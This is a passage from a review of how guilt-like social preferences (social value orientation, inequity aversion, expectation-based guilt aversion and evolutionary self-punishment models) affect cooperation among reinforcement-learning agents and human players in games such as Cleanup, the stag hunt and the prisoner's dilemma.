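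The uniform 90° groups produced far more reward but divided it very unequally. Every agent preferred the others to have the reward, but some agents still had to collect it. Most specialised in helping, while a few went against their own preference and collected the reward. Collective return doesn't show this inequality, so McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2.

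The paper concludes that diversity helps, but its experiment doesn't separate the effect of diversity from that of the average orientation. It included no uniform groups at 60° or 75°, where the mixed groups did best. A target of 75° also gives an agent more reason to eat than one of 90°, because the agent meets it when the others average about 3.7 times its own reward. Mixed and uniform groups can be compared at the same average orientation only at 45°, where mixed groups earned 764 in HarvestPatch and 6 in Cleanup, and uniform groups earned 666 and 1. The HarvestPatch difference is small compared with the standard deviation among the mixed populations, which was 236.

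Among the mixed groups in HarvestPatch, a wider spread of targets was associated with a slightly higher median return when the average target was high, which is some evidence that diversity helps. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

The link between an agent's target and its behaviour is clearer. In one successful mixed population per game, agents with higher targets left more of the last apples uneaten, kept further from others while harvesting, and cleaned more waste. They also tended to leave for the river while they could still see apples. The penalty is not defined in terms of patches or rivers, so the agents had to discover these behaviours themselves.

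### Agents with unequal opportunities

A 45° target, like inequity aversion, can penalise agents whose equal effort earns unequal rewards. *Fairness over Equality* (February 2026) compared the two preferences in a ten-agent version of Harvest, where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and the other five earned 1.5. A beam removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps.

If all ten agents ate the same number of apples, a low earner would observe an angle of about 65° and a high earner one of about 32°. Both would miss the 45° target and lose reward.

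The two preferences failed in different ways. Under inequity aversion, the low earners received such a heavy penalty for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under the target angle, returns were higher and conflict was lower, but the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners. Low and high earners fired equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of the game. Removing a high earner narrows the gap in rewards, which the target angle encourages.

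The psychological SVO formula would not create this incentive. It counts the victim's lost apples as a loss to the agent that fired, so firing would increase that agent's reward only if its own gain outweighed the loss. The failure comes from the preference for equality that the 45° target introduces, not from concern for others as such.

The paper's other game, Coins, has two agents, red and blue, and coins of both colours. An agent gains 1 for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Agents without a social preference took every coin regardless of colour and averaged a return of zero. When one agent earned more per coin than the other, inequity aversion led to some cooperation, though the higher-earning agent still struggled to learn to cooperate. Agents with a target angle did little better than agents with no social preference. They did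 worse than inequity-averse agents even when both agents earned the same per coin and the experimenters had searched for the best target-angle settings.

Negative rewards may partly explain the poor result in Coins. If one agent has a reward of 1 and the other −1, the ratio is −1 and the angle is −45°. Swapping the rewards gives the same angle, so an agent that has gained at another's expense gets the same angle as one that has made a sacrifice. *Fairness over Equality* points out this ambiguity but does not test whether it caused the poor result.

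Differences between agents can also prevent a model from producing guilt where one would expect it. The paper gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If that prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer gets five years and the partner gets three. A model that triggers guilt only when an agent is better off than the other therefore produces none. If the model includes any envy, it also penalises the betrayer for being worse off.

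The proposed solution is to measure how well each agent has done on a scale from its own worst result to its own best. On that scale the betrayer scores 1 and the victim 0. Each agent also has its own weight, so that agents with more influence on the game can have a stronger social preference, and agents exchange information only with those they can see. With these changes, agents using either inequity aversion or the target angle cooperated faster or more fully, and the low earners in Harvest no longer singled out the high earners. The experiments made all three changes at once, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

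### Adding up rewards or comparing them

Two other papers come closer to testing inequity aversion against the psychological version of SVO. In the two-agent experiments of Wei and colleagues, one baseline rewarded each agent with the group's average reward, which amounts to an SVO of 45°. Pairs with this shared reward earned more than inequity-averse pairs in both games.

But in all ten Cleanup runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other ate the apples. On the equality scale above, the 45° pairs scored 0.06 and the inequity-averse pairs 0.60. This is because the formula rewards a 45° agent only for the total, so six apples for one agent and none for the other count exactly as much as three each.

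In their more successful combination of altruism and fairness, Wei and colleagues weighted an agent's own return at 0.3 and the other's at 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 67°, ignoring the fairness part. Extreme altruism made both the rewards and the cleaning very unequal, as in McKee and colleagues' groups where every agent had an angle of 90°.

Mohamed and colleagues (October 2026) provide a broader comparison. They gave agents one of three preferences: inequity aversion, SVO, or simple benevolence, which adds a share of the others' average outcome to an agent's own reward. Their SVO formula uses cosine and sine, but adds the result to the reward the agent already gets from the game:

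U = own reward + a × (cos θ × own outcome + sin θ × others' average outcome)

The agent's own outcome therefore counts twice. In a single round with a = 1, an angle of 45° weights the agent's own payoff by about 1.71 and the others' by 0.71, which is equivalent to an ordinary SVO angle of only 22.5°.

The main aim was to find out whether these preferences work when agents cannot see one another's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then uses what it has learned to estimate, from its observations of another agent, what it would have earned in that agent's place. This works best when all the agents value the same things.

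An agent can use the estimate to add a social term to its reward, or it can leave the reward alone and give its own actions more or less credit depending on how others fared. Inequity aversion worked only with the first method, and it also needed an estimate of future rewards. Benevolence generally worked better with the second.

Besides Cleanup and Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, the agents played Escape Room. Pulling a lever reduces an agent's reward by 1. If at least three of the five agents pull it in the same step, a door opens and each agent at the door gains 10. The highest possible total is 17, when three agents pull the lever and two escape. The table shows average totals and, for the apple games, the average return of the poorest agent. Where agents estimate rewards, inequity aversion uses the first method and the other two preferences use the second.

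| Preference | Escape Room (5 agents) | Cleanup (5): total | Cleanup: poorest | Commons Harvest (7): total | Commons Harvest: poorest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Inequity aversion, sees rewards | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| SVO, sees rewards | 14.9 | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Benevolence, sees rewards | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion, estimates rewards | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |
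| SVO, estimates rewards | 4.7 | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Benevolence, estimates rewards | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |

SVO failed most clearly in Escape Room when agents had to estimate rewards. An agent will pull the lever only if it gives the others' gains enough weight to outweigh its own loss. With a 45° angle, and counting only a single step, an agent whose pull would open the door gains from pulling if a is above about 0.35. When Mohamed and colleagues added the social term to the reward, tuning produced a much smaller weight, and the agents reached only about half of the best total, even with estimated future rewards. In the second method, others can count for at most tan θ times as much as the agent itself, however large a becomes, while benevolence has no such limit.

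In Cleanup, agents with social value orientation (SVO) and access to rewards earned about 45% more total reward than inequity-averse agents with the same access, but the poorest SVO agent earned almost nothing. Two SVO agents typically did most of the cleaning while the others ate. Inequity-averse agents using estimated rewards came close to the SVO total without this division of labour.

Inequity aversion with visible rewards had its worst result in Commons Harvest, though that result varied widely between runs (−1,935 ± 4,576, 95% interval). Social value orientation (SVO) had the highest total return, more than three times that of agents with no preference, but its poorest agent earned 3, compared with 28 for an agent in a selfish group.

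A control in this game is a reason not to credit SVO with all of its gains. Setting θ to 0° removes all concern for others and only scales up the agent's own reward. This raised the total from 211 to 302, and the lowest-earning agent earned 31, more than under any social preference. Rescaling rewards can change how well an agent learns, even if it doesn't change the agent's goal. The remaining rise from 302 to 744 is still large.

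Increasing the number of agents in Cleanup from five to seven reduced the total under inequity aversion with visible rewards from 964 to 345. The total under SVO stayed at about 1,370, although the poorest agent again earned nothing. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that each inequity-averse agent in a larger group has more others to fall behind, but they did not test this explanation.

They also tried Cleanup with two of the five agents valuing each apple at 2 instead of 1. Under every preference, those two ate about as many apples as the others, so their return was about twice as high. Inequity aversion didn't correct the difference even when agents could see it, possibly because tuning had selected only a weak penalty for being ahead. In *Fairness over Equality*, where the weight on being behind was much larger, inequity-averse agents did respond to unequal rewards, with the harmful results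 described above.

Across these experiments, preferences that add up rewards tend to increase what a group produces, and preferences that compare rewards tend to divide it more evenly. Inequity aversion broke this pattern in Escape Room, where it reached the best total, and in Commons Harvest, where it collapsed and left nobody well off. Mohamed and colleagues also tuned each type of agent separately, so the table compares the best versions they found and does not isolate the effect of the preference.

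### Explicit guilt against SVO

No published study appears to compare SVO with an explicit model of guilt, in which an agent is penalised for its own harmful acts. The comparisons above all use inequity aversion as a proxy for guilt.

The closest work comes from Collins, who summarises two separate projects. One added emotions to agents that had a social value orientation (SVO). The agents played Colored Trails, a repeated negotiation game, against random opponents. After doing badly, an agent became more likely to act spitefully by maximising its lead over its opponent. After doing well, it became more likely to act passively and avoid inequality. Populations with these emotions had significantly less inequality than populations that always followed their SVO. But the emotions depended on an agent's own success or failure, not on what it had done to others, so they resemble mood more than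 guilt.

Collins's other project models something closer to guilt. Its agents foraged for resources to survive and penalised themselves whenever they could have helped another agent with little loss or risk to themselves but did not. Collins calls this penalty analogous to guilt or regret. The agents learned the best cooperative strategies from less experience than ordinary reinforcement learners did, but the experiment did not include agents with an SVO. It also relied on rules written specifically for that environment to decide when an agent had failed to help.

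A direct comparison would need situations in which the models predict different behaviour. One is when a partner keeps defecting. In the running example, an agent with an SVO above 33.7° keeps cooperating, while an agent that incurs guilt only for exploiting cooperators stops. Another is when an agent gets ahead by luck. Inequity aversion and a 45° target penalise the agent for being ahead, whatever the cause, and an agent with a high SVO would give away some of its winnings if its partner gained enough from them. An agent that incurs guilt only for doing harm would have no reason to share.

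## Guilt as falling short of a partner's expectations

Under guilt aversion, an agent's guilt depends on how its partner's payoff compares with what the partner expected, not with what the agent has. If the partner gets 3, the agent incurs no guilt when the partner expected 2, but it does when the partner expected 5, even if the agent itself ends up with nothing.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, turned this idea into a general formula. With two players, the utility of player i is

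U_i = m_i − k × max(0, E_j − m_j)

where m_i and m_j are the two players' payoffs, E_j is the payoff that player j expected before the game began, and k is i's sensitivity to guilt. The full version leaves out any part of the shortfall that i could not have prevented. Player i cannot observe E_j, so it has to rely on a belief about j's belief. Economists call games in which utility depends on beliefs as well as actions psychological games.

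In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator who is sure that you will cooperate expects 3. If you defect, that player gets 0 and guilt reduces your payoff from 5 to 5 − 3k, so cooperating is better for you once k is above 2/3. Guilt can therefore make mutual cooperation stable. But mutual defection remains stable too, because when both players expect defection, each expects 1 and gets 1, and neither feels guilt. Battigalli and Dufwenberg prove more generally that when players move simultaneously and chance plays no part, any outcome that is stable for selfish players who don't randomise is also stable for guilt-averse ones.

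They also define "guilt from blame", in which a player dislikes being thought to have let someone down on purpose. Suppose Ann and Bob can each steal Cleo's $2, and Cleo sees only that her money is gone. If Ann steals alone, she causes the whole loss, but Cleo may blame her for only half of it. With k between 1 and 2, ordinary guilt is enough to keep both honest, but guilt from blame is not. Under the definitions used here, guilt from blame is closer to shame.

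### A promise in a trust game

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested guilt aversion on students who played a trust game once. Player A chooses Out, which pays both players $5, or In, which leaves the decision to player B. B can then take $14 and leave A with nothing, or roll a die. If B rolls, B gets $10 whatever the die shows, and A gets $12 unless it shows a one, in which case A gets nothing. Rolling therefore gives A $10 on average. A selfish player B never rolls, so a player A who foresees this chooses Out.

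Let q be B's estimate of the probability A gives to B rolling. B then believes that A expects 10q dollars. If B doesn't roll, A gets nothing, which is 10q dollars less than B thinks A expected. Not rolling is therefore worth 14 − 10kq to B, while rolling is worth 10, so rolling is better when kq is above 0.4.

| B's estimate of how likely A thinks a roll is (q) | Payoff B believes A expects | Guilt sensitivity (k) above which B should roll |
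|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10 | 0.4 |
| 80% | $8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | $5 | 0.8 |
| 20% | $2 | 2 |
| 0% | $0 | No value is high enough |

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's full formula would make the condition slightly stricter (k × q above 0.48), because A might have lost the die roll anyway. If A cares only about money, A should choose In only if A expects to get at least $5 from it. So when A chooses In, B has reason to think q is at least 50%, and under the simpler condition a B with k above 0.8 should honour A's trust.

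In some sessions, B could first send A a written message. This raised the share of B players who rolled from 44% to 67%, and from 25% to 49% when Out paid $7 instead of $5. Across both versions, 79% of the B players who promised to roll did so, compared with 33% of those who sent no promise. Part of that difference may be because people who already intended to roll were more willing to promise it.

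After choosing, the B players guessed what the A players had expected. Those who rolled gave higher guesses in all five versions of the experiment, as guilt aversion predicts. In the version without messages, those who rolled guessed 54% on average, and those who didn't guessed 40%.

Other results from the same experiment fit the theory less well. B players who promised guessed only about 8 percentage points higher than those who didn't, which seems a small difference to explain a 46-point gap in rolling. When A sent the message instead, B players guessed about 58% on average, compared with 46% without messages, yet only 39% of them rolled.

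### Do expectations change what people do?

The link between guesses and choices could also arise because choices shape guesses. Under the "false consensus effect", people assume that others think as they do, so a B player who has decided to roll may suppose that most people would roll and that the A players expect it. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledged that their design could not rule this out.

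In *Testing Guilt Aversion*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2007) removed the problem by showing each decision-maker their partner's actual guess. The partners guessed without knowing that their guesses would be shared, so they had no reason to exaggerate. If guilt aversion matters, people should give more to partners who expect more.

| Experiment | Pairs analysed | Correlation between the partner's guess and generosity |
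|---|---|---|
| Dividing money with a stranger | 84 | −0.075 |
| Returning part of an investment | 88 | 0.085 |
| The trust game above | 44 | −0.071 |

None of these correlations differed significantly from zero. In the trust game, B players who rolled had seen an average guess of 42%, and those who didn't roll had seen 46%. The samples were too small to rule out a weak effect. With 44 pairs, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.36 to 0.23. The average effect could also be near zero because some people give more when a partner expects more and others give less.

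Other experiments have led to different explanations of why promises work. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, found that changes in expectations could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people value keeping a promise for its own sake. Charness and Dufwenberg (2008), in *Broken Promises*, let players send only a bare, ready-made promise, and found that behaviour was much the same as without messages. They interpreted their results as mainly supporting guilt aversion over a dislike of lying. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports that repeating the original experiment under stricter anonymity gave statistically indistinguishable results, so the wish to impress an onlooker probably does not explain the effect of promises.

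The experiments by Ellingsen and colleagues are the most direct test of the formula, because participants were shown their partners' expectations, which could not have come from the participants' own intentions. The results suggest that guilt aversion is weak in people, at least towards strangers. A designer can still build guilt aversion into an artificial agent, but has to show that it works in the agent without relying on the human evidence.

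### The stag hunt

Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, gave reinforcement learners this kind of guilt. "Theory of mind" is the ability to represent what others think. They tested the agents in the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. One version has these rewards:

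| Reward to you | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 4 | 0 |
| You hunt hare | 3 | 2 |

Each player does better by hunting the same animal as the other. Hunting stag together and hunting hare together are therefore both stable outcomes, although both players prefer hunting stag together.

Hunting stag is risky because it earns more on average than hunting hare only if the other player is more than two-thirds likely to hunt stag too. Agents act more or less at random at the start of training. If each hunts stag half the time, hunting stag earns an average of 2 and hunting hare earns 2.5. Both agents therefore learn to hunt hare more often, which makes hunting stag even less rewarding.

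### How the agent works out its guilt

The agent keeps two estimates. One, p, is the probability that its partner cooperates, which here means hunting stag. The other, q, is its estimate of how likely the partner thinks the agent itself is to cooperate. Both agents learn after each game whether the other cooperated. The agent then goes through these steps:

1. It predicts the partner's choice by working out what would pay a selfish player who believes q. If q is 0.5, for example, it predicts hare.
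2. It becomes more confident in this way of predicting if the prediction was right, and less confident if it was wrong.
3. It moves p towards the prediction and q towards what it has just done itself. The more confident it is, the further it moves them.
4. It uses p and q to calculate the reward that the partner expected.
5. It subtracts k times any shortfall in the partner's reward from its own reward, and learns from the result.

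Suppose p and q are both 0.8. The expected reward is the average of the partner's four possible rewards, weighted by their probabilities:

0.64 × 4 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.16 × 3 + 0.04 × 2 = 3.12

If the agent hunts hare while its partner hunts stag, the partner gets 0, which is 3.12 below its expected payoff. With k = 1, the agent's reward drops from 3 to −0.12. If both hunt stag, the partner gets 4 and there is no guilt.

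The agent can incur guilt even when both hunt hare, because the partner gets 2 after expecting 3.12. This differs from inequity aversion, which gives no penalty when both players get 2. Nguyen and colleagues show that if k is high enough, hunting stag becomes the better choice whatever the partner does:

| Value of p and q | Reward the partner expects | k needed for stag to be better even against a hare hunter |
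|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.92 | No value is high enough |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | Above 8 |
| 0.8 | 3.12 | Above 2 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that guilt can turn a game with two stable outcomes into one where only joint stag hunting is stable. This is compatible with Battigalli and Dufwenberg's proof, despite appearing to contradict it, because Nguyen and colleagues hold the partner's expectation fixed above 2, while Battigalli and Dufwenberg require expectations to be correct. If both agents keep hunting hare, each should come to expect 2, and the guilt disappears. Guilt can therefore push learners away from hunting hare only while their expectations are high. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that agents who start with low expectations have to raise them during training.

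### Experiments

In the simplest test, two agents repeatedly played a one-step stag hunt with rewards of 40, 30, 20 and 0. Nguyen and colleagues varied how likely each agent was to cooperate at the start and measured cooperation after 500 steps. The full agents cooperated more than guilt-averse agents whose q never changed, especially when both agents started out unlikely to cooperate.

All these agents had k = 200, so a shortfall of 1 gave an agent a penalty of 200, five times the highest reward in the game. A k just above 2 would have been enough in this game if the partner expected at least 30. The experiment therefore shows the effect of an overwhelming aversion to guilt.

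Another test paired agents at random within groups for 5,000 rounds. Groups of guilt-averse agents earned more than groups of "Pavlov" agents, which become more likely to hunt stag after both players make the same choice and less likely after they make different ones. Adding one guilt-averse agent to a small Pavlov group also raised the group's reward. In larger groups, agents with theory of mind but no guilt learned to cooperate much more slowly than agents with both, which suggests that modelling a partner's beliefs is not enough by itself.

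In their main comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tested four types of neural-network learner, including one with inequity aversion, on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and stationary hares. To catch the stag, both agents had to reach it at the same moment. The game ended as soon as either agent reached a hare, so an agent that took a hare could leave the other with nothing.

| Learner | Starting near the stag | Starting near the hares |
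|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Did not learn to cooperate | Learned to hunt hare very early |
| Inequity-averse | Learned to cooperate | Learned to cooperate, but slowest of the three |
| Guilt-averse, q never changes | About the same as inequity-averse | Faster than inequity-averse |
| Guilt-averse with theory of mind | About the same as inequity-averse | Fastest |

Nguyen and colleagues present these results as learning curves without final cooperation rates, so it is hard to say how large the differences were. They also do not state what weights they gave the inequity-averse agents, and other weights might have changed the ranking. The advantage of guilt aversion near the hares fits the calculation above, because agents that start there often both catch hares, an outcome that can trigger guilt but not inequity aversion.

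In the last games, set on an island, agents earned a reward of 300 for killing a beast and 10 for picking up a treasure. The beast could fight back, and attacking it together was faster and safer. Nguyen and colleagues added theory of mind and guilt to EDTI, a method that rewards agents for exploring in ways that influence one another. The modified agents learned sooner to attack together, and the method also helped a team of four. This comparison does not separate the effect of guilt from that of theory of mind.

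### Low, mistaken and feigned expectations

The stag hunt is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Once both agents hunt stag, neither can gain by switching to hare, so guilt is needed only to get them both to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent can always gain 2 by exploiting a cooperator, so guilt has to deter exploitation for as long as the agents play. Nguyen and colleagues did not test the prisoner's dilemma.

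This way of updating q could be a problem, because each defection lowers the agent's estimate of what its partner expects. Suppose k is 0.8. If the partner always cooperates and q is 1, exploiting the partner is worth 5 − 0.8 × 3, or 2.6, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. But if a few exploratory defections lower q to 0.8, exploiting is worth 3.08. The agent then has a reason to defect again, which lowers q further. An agent that always defects would come to believe that nobody expects anything better, and so incur no guilt.

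The agent can also misjudge its partner because it assumes the partner is selfish. With q at 0.6, it predicts that the partner will hunt hare, although a guilt-averse partner might well hunt stag. The agent also needs to be given its partner's possible rewards and, after each game, a label for whether the partner cooperated. In the island games, the experimenters supplied this label, counting any agent that had attacked the beast at least once as cooperative.

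A partner could also exploit guilt by pretending to expect a lot. In the prisoner's dilemma, a defector who is sure that you will cooperate expects 5. If you defect, the defector gets 1, which is 4 less than expected, so defecting is worth 1 − 4k to you and cooperating is worth 0. If k is above 0.25, you will cooperate with someone you believe is exploiting you. Inequity aversion never has this effect. The formula gives every expectation equal weight, so a designer who wanted to ignore unreasonable ones would need a separate rule for what a partner is entitled to expect.

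Ellingsen and colleagues anticipated such exaggeration, so they did not tell recipients that anyone would see their guesses. Charness and Dufwenberg joke that authors may hint that they expect a good journal to accept their paper, so that a guilt-averse referee will hesitate to reject it. The agents of Nguyen and colleagues are partly protected because they estimate q from their own past behaviour, not from anything a partner tells them. But this also prevents them from learning what a particular partner expects.

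Newer learning methods could make this kind of manipulation easier. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes agents that predict how their actions will change other agents' beliefs over several steps, and learn to shift those beliefs in whichever direction earns more reward. Depending on the game, they may encourage cooperation, conceal information or cause confusion. Such an agent could earn more reward by making a guilt-averse partner overestimate what the agent expects, though no published experiment appears to have tested this.

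There has been little further work on belief-based guilt in learning agents. *Expectation vs. Reality* (2024) develops ways to verify psychological games formally, but does not involve learning. Mehta and Shah cite *Guilt in Games* in their 2026 paper on reinforcement learning, but base their test environment on a human experiment about responsibility for a partner's outcomes. No learning agent published since 2025 appears to calculate guilt from what it believes its partner expected.

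## Guilt as self-punishment after counted offences

An agent can also incur guilt by counting its own offences, without comparing payoffs or guessing what its partner expected. In *Social Manifestation of Guilt Leads to Stable Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues (2017) designed such agents and made them compete with guiltless ones in an evolutionary simulation. Two of the team, Luís Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han, later extended the model with Theodor Cimpeanu in a 2023 manuscript and the 2025 journal article.

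As described earlier, each agent's guilt level g rises by 1 with every offence. Once g exceeds a fixed threshold G, the agent pays γ to lower it by 1, and some agents then cooperate for the rest of the match. An agent with a threshold of 0 therefore reacts to its first offence, an agent with a threshold of 3 reacts to its fourth, and an agent with an infinite threshold never reacts. (The written definition has agents react when g reaches G, but the payoff formulas have them react one offence later. The numbers below follow the formulas.)

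Pereira and colleagues interpret the payment as a sincere apology or, where the agent cannot apologise, as self-punishment, and the partner receives nothing in either case. They took the counter and the threshold from a battlefield robot design by Ronald Arkin and a co-author. In that design, a guilt value rises after each wrongful lethal action and eventually stops the robot from using lethal force. The design did not address whether guilt could survive competition.

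### Social and non-social guilt

An agent with non-social guilt counts each of its own defections as an offence. An agent with social guilt counts its defection only if its partner cooperated, or defected and then punished itself. If its partner is an unrepentant defector, the agent incurs no guilt and keeps defecting. Pereira and colleagues justify this by appealing to the common-sense view that guilt about harming someone makes sense only if that person is not also trying to harm you, a condition they say fails in war.

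The 2017 model has five strategies, all with a threshold of either 0 or infinity:

| Strategy | Label in 2017 | First move | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | C | Cooperates | Always cooperates |
| Guilt-prone cooperator | CGC | Cooperates | Always cooperates, so never incurs guilt |
| Unrepentant defector | D | Defects | Always defects and pays nothing |
| Pretender | DGD | Defects | Pays γ after each offence but keeps defecting |
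| Reformer | DGC | Defects | Pays γ once, then cooperates |

Pereira and colleagues studied social and non-social guilt in separate populations. Cimpeanu and colleagues put both in the same population, which gives two types of pretender (DGDN and DGDS) and two types of reformer (DGCN and DGCS), where N stands for non-social and S for social. They left out the guilt-prone cooperator because it behaves exactly like the ordinary one. They also reduced the payoffs of only the social types, to account for finding out whether a partner is guilty.

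Both teams ran most of their experiments on a simple prisoner's dilemma, the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. These are the parameters:

| Parameter | Symbol | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds per match | Ω | 10 (also 100 and 1,000 in 2017) |
| Guilt cost | γ | Mostly 0 to 10 |
| Guilt threshold | G | 0 or infinity (also values in between in 2017) |
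| Cost of checking a partner | γ_s | 0 to 2 (2025 only) |
| Benefit and cost of cooperation | b, c | Mostly b = 2 or 4, with c = 1 |
| Strength of selection in copying | β | 1 |
| Population size | N | 100 if anyone can meet anyone, 900 or 1,000 on networks |

With b = 2 and c = 1, the four payoffs are T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1.

### A ten-round match

Suppose a reformer with a threshold of 0 and a guilt cost of 1 plays ten rounds with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Its partner is an unrepentant defector, so both defect in the first round and earn 1 each.

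Under non-social guilt, the reformer then deducts 1 from its own score, leaving it with 0, and cooperates for the other nine rounds while the defector exploits it every time. The reformer finishes with 0 and the defector with 1 + 9 × 5 = 46. Under social guilt, the defector shows no remorse, so the reformer incurs no guilt. They both defect in all ten rounds and each finish with 10.

Two reformers do much better, whichever kind of guilt they have. Each defects once, loses 1 as self-punishment and then cooperates nine times, finishing with 1 − 1 + 9 × 3 = 27. Guilt moves this pair from mutual defection to cooperation, which inequity aversion cannot do.

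These totals agree with the payoff formulas of Pereira and colleagues, which give averages per round. The rest of this table comes from the same formulas. Each entry is the total for the strategy on the left. Where the totals for the two kinds of guilt differ, the second number is for social guilt.

| | Against a cooperator | Against an unrepentant defector | Against a pretender | Against a reformer |
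|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 30 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Unrepentant defector | 50 | 10 | 10 | 46 / 10 |
| Pretender | 40 | 0 / 10 | 0 | 36 |
| Reformer | 31 | 0 / 10 | 0 | 27 |

Social guilt protects the reformer from unrepentant defectors but not from pretenders. A pretender punishes itself for its first offence, which is enough to make a social reformer punish itself too and start cooperating. The pretender then keeps defecting, but the reformer never goes back to defecting, so it finishes with 0 while the pretender gets 36.

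### How the population evolves

Pereira and colleagues use a well-mixed population of 100 agents. Each agent's score is its average payoff against the others, and agents copy higher scorers by the rule given earlier. Agents also switch to a strategy at random, but Pereira and colleagues assume this is so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears.

The population therefore consists of a single strategy almost all the time, and what matters is how often one newcomer can replace everyone else. For a newcomer with strategy A in a population using strategy B, the probability is

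1 / (1 + Σ_i Π_j e^(−β(F_A(j) − F_B(j))))

where F_A(j) and F_B(j) are the average payoffs when j agents use A, the sum runs over i from 1 to N − 1, and each product runs over j from 1 to i. If the strategies earn the same, the probability is 1/N, or 1% here.

In the donation game with b = 2, a lone defector takes over a population of cooperators nearly two-thirds of the time. A lone social reformer with a guilt penalty of 1.1 takes over a population of unrepentant defectors about 7% of the time, which is seven times the rate expected from chance alone. The first social reformer loses nothing, because it defects against defectors and incurs no guilt penalty. If copying happens to produce a second one, the two gain from cooperating with each other.

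Combining these probabilities for all pairs of strategies gives the share of time the population spends using each strategy. A result of 67% for reformers means that the whole population consists of reformers 67% of the time, not that 67% of agents are reformers at any given moment.

Both teams also use a quicker test called risk dominance. Strategy A is risk-dominant over strategy B if A earns more on average when half the population uses each. In a large population, A is then more likely to replace B than B is to replace A, though both replacements may be unlikely.

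### Results with and without social guilt

With non-social guilt, the population consisted of unrepentant defectors 100% of the time at each of the guilt costs that Pereira and colleagues report in detail (0.5, 1.1 and 10). Adjusting the cost cannot change this, because an unrepentant defector earns more than a reformer against either type of partner (in the ten-round match, 10 to 0 against a defector and 46 to 27 against a reformer). This holds for any positive guilt cost and any prisoner's dilemma payoffs.

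With social guilt, the result depends on the cost:

| Guilt cost (b = 2, c = 1) | Most common strategy | Share of time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Unrepentant defector | 72% |
| 1.1 | Reformer | 67% |
| 10 | Unrepentant defector | 100% |

For a threshold of 0, Pereira and colleagues show that social reformers are risk-dominant over both pretenders and unrepentant defectors when

(T + P − R − S)/2 < γ < (Ω − 1)(R − P)

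In the donation game with b = 2, the guilt cost has to be between 1 and 9. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, it has to be between 1.5 and 18, so the cost of 1 in the example above is too low.

The guilt penalty has a lower limit because of pretenders. A reformer is penalised for one offence and a pretender for ten, so raising the penalty hurts pretenders far more. In an even mix of the two, pretenders average 18 per match and reformers 13.5 when the penalty is 1 per offence, but pretenders average 8 and reformers 12.5 when it is 2. If the penalty is too low, pretenders can replace reformers, and unrepentant defectors can then replace pretenders because they aren't penalised.

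The upper limit comes from comparing reformers with unrepentant defectors. A pair of reformers gains 2 per round from cooperating instead of defecting, which is 18 over nine rounds. If guilt reduces their payoff by more than that, they would have done better to keep defecting. Longer matches leave more time to make up the loss, so with 100 rounds the upper limit rises to 198.

Within this range, reformers were the most common strategy only for costs between about 1.0 and 1.5 when b was 2, and between about 1.0 and 5.0 when b was 4. This is because plain cooperators can replace reformers once the cost exceeds the minimum that keeps pretenders out. With the running example's payoffs and a cost of 2, cooperators average 28.5 in an even mix with reformers, who average 28. With a cost of 10, reformers average only 20. Cooperators have no defence against unrepentant defectors, so once they replace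 reformers, the population soon ends up defecting. Cooperation is therefore highest when the cost of guilt is just high enough to deter pretenders.

### More tolerant agents

Pereira and colleagues also tested agents that commit several offences before they react. The lower limit on the guilt cost stays the same, but the upper limit falls to (Ω − G − 1)(R − P), because two such agents spend fewer rounds cooperating. With the running payoffs and ten rounds, the limits are:

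| Threshold (G) | Rounds in which two reformers cooperate | Guilt cost for which reformers are risk-dominant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1.5 to 18 |
| 3 | 6 | 1.5 to 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.5 to 2 |
| 9 | 0 | None |

In the simulations, reformers were common across a wide range of intermediate thresholds, and unrepentant defectors took over when the threshold was too high. But reformers can still defect often, and those with a threshold of 5 defect on each other in six rounds out of ten. Cooperation was highest at the lowest threshold that brought reformers near their maximum frequency.

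Even with a threshold of 0, reformers defect in the first round. When reformers held the population 67% of the time, cooperators of both kinds held it about another 4%, so the overall rate of cooperation was about 64%. Each population contained only one guilt threshold at a time, so the experiments do not show whether quick reformers would survive among slower ones, a question Pereira and colleagues left to future work.

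### The cost of checking a partner

In the 2017 model, social agents can find out whether a partner feels guilt without losing any payoff. Cimpeanu and colleagues argue that observing and understanding others takes effort, and that non-social guilt might win because it avoids that effort. Their payoff formulas deduct for checking once if a social reformer's partner cooperates or shows guilt, and in every round if the partner is an unrepentant defector. With the running example's payoffs and a deduction of 0.5 per check, a social reformer gets 5 from ten rounds against an unrepentant defector, who gets 10.

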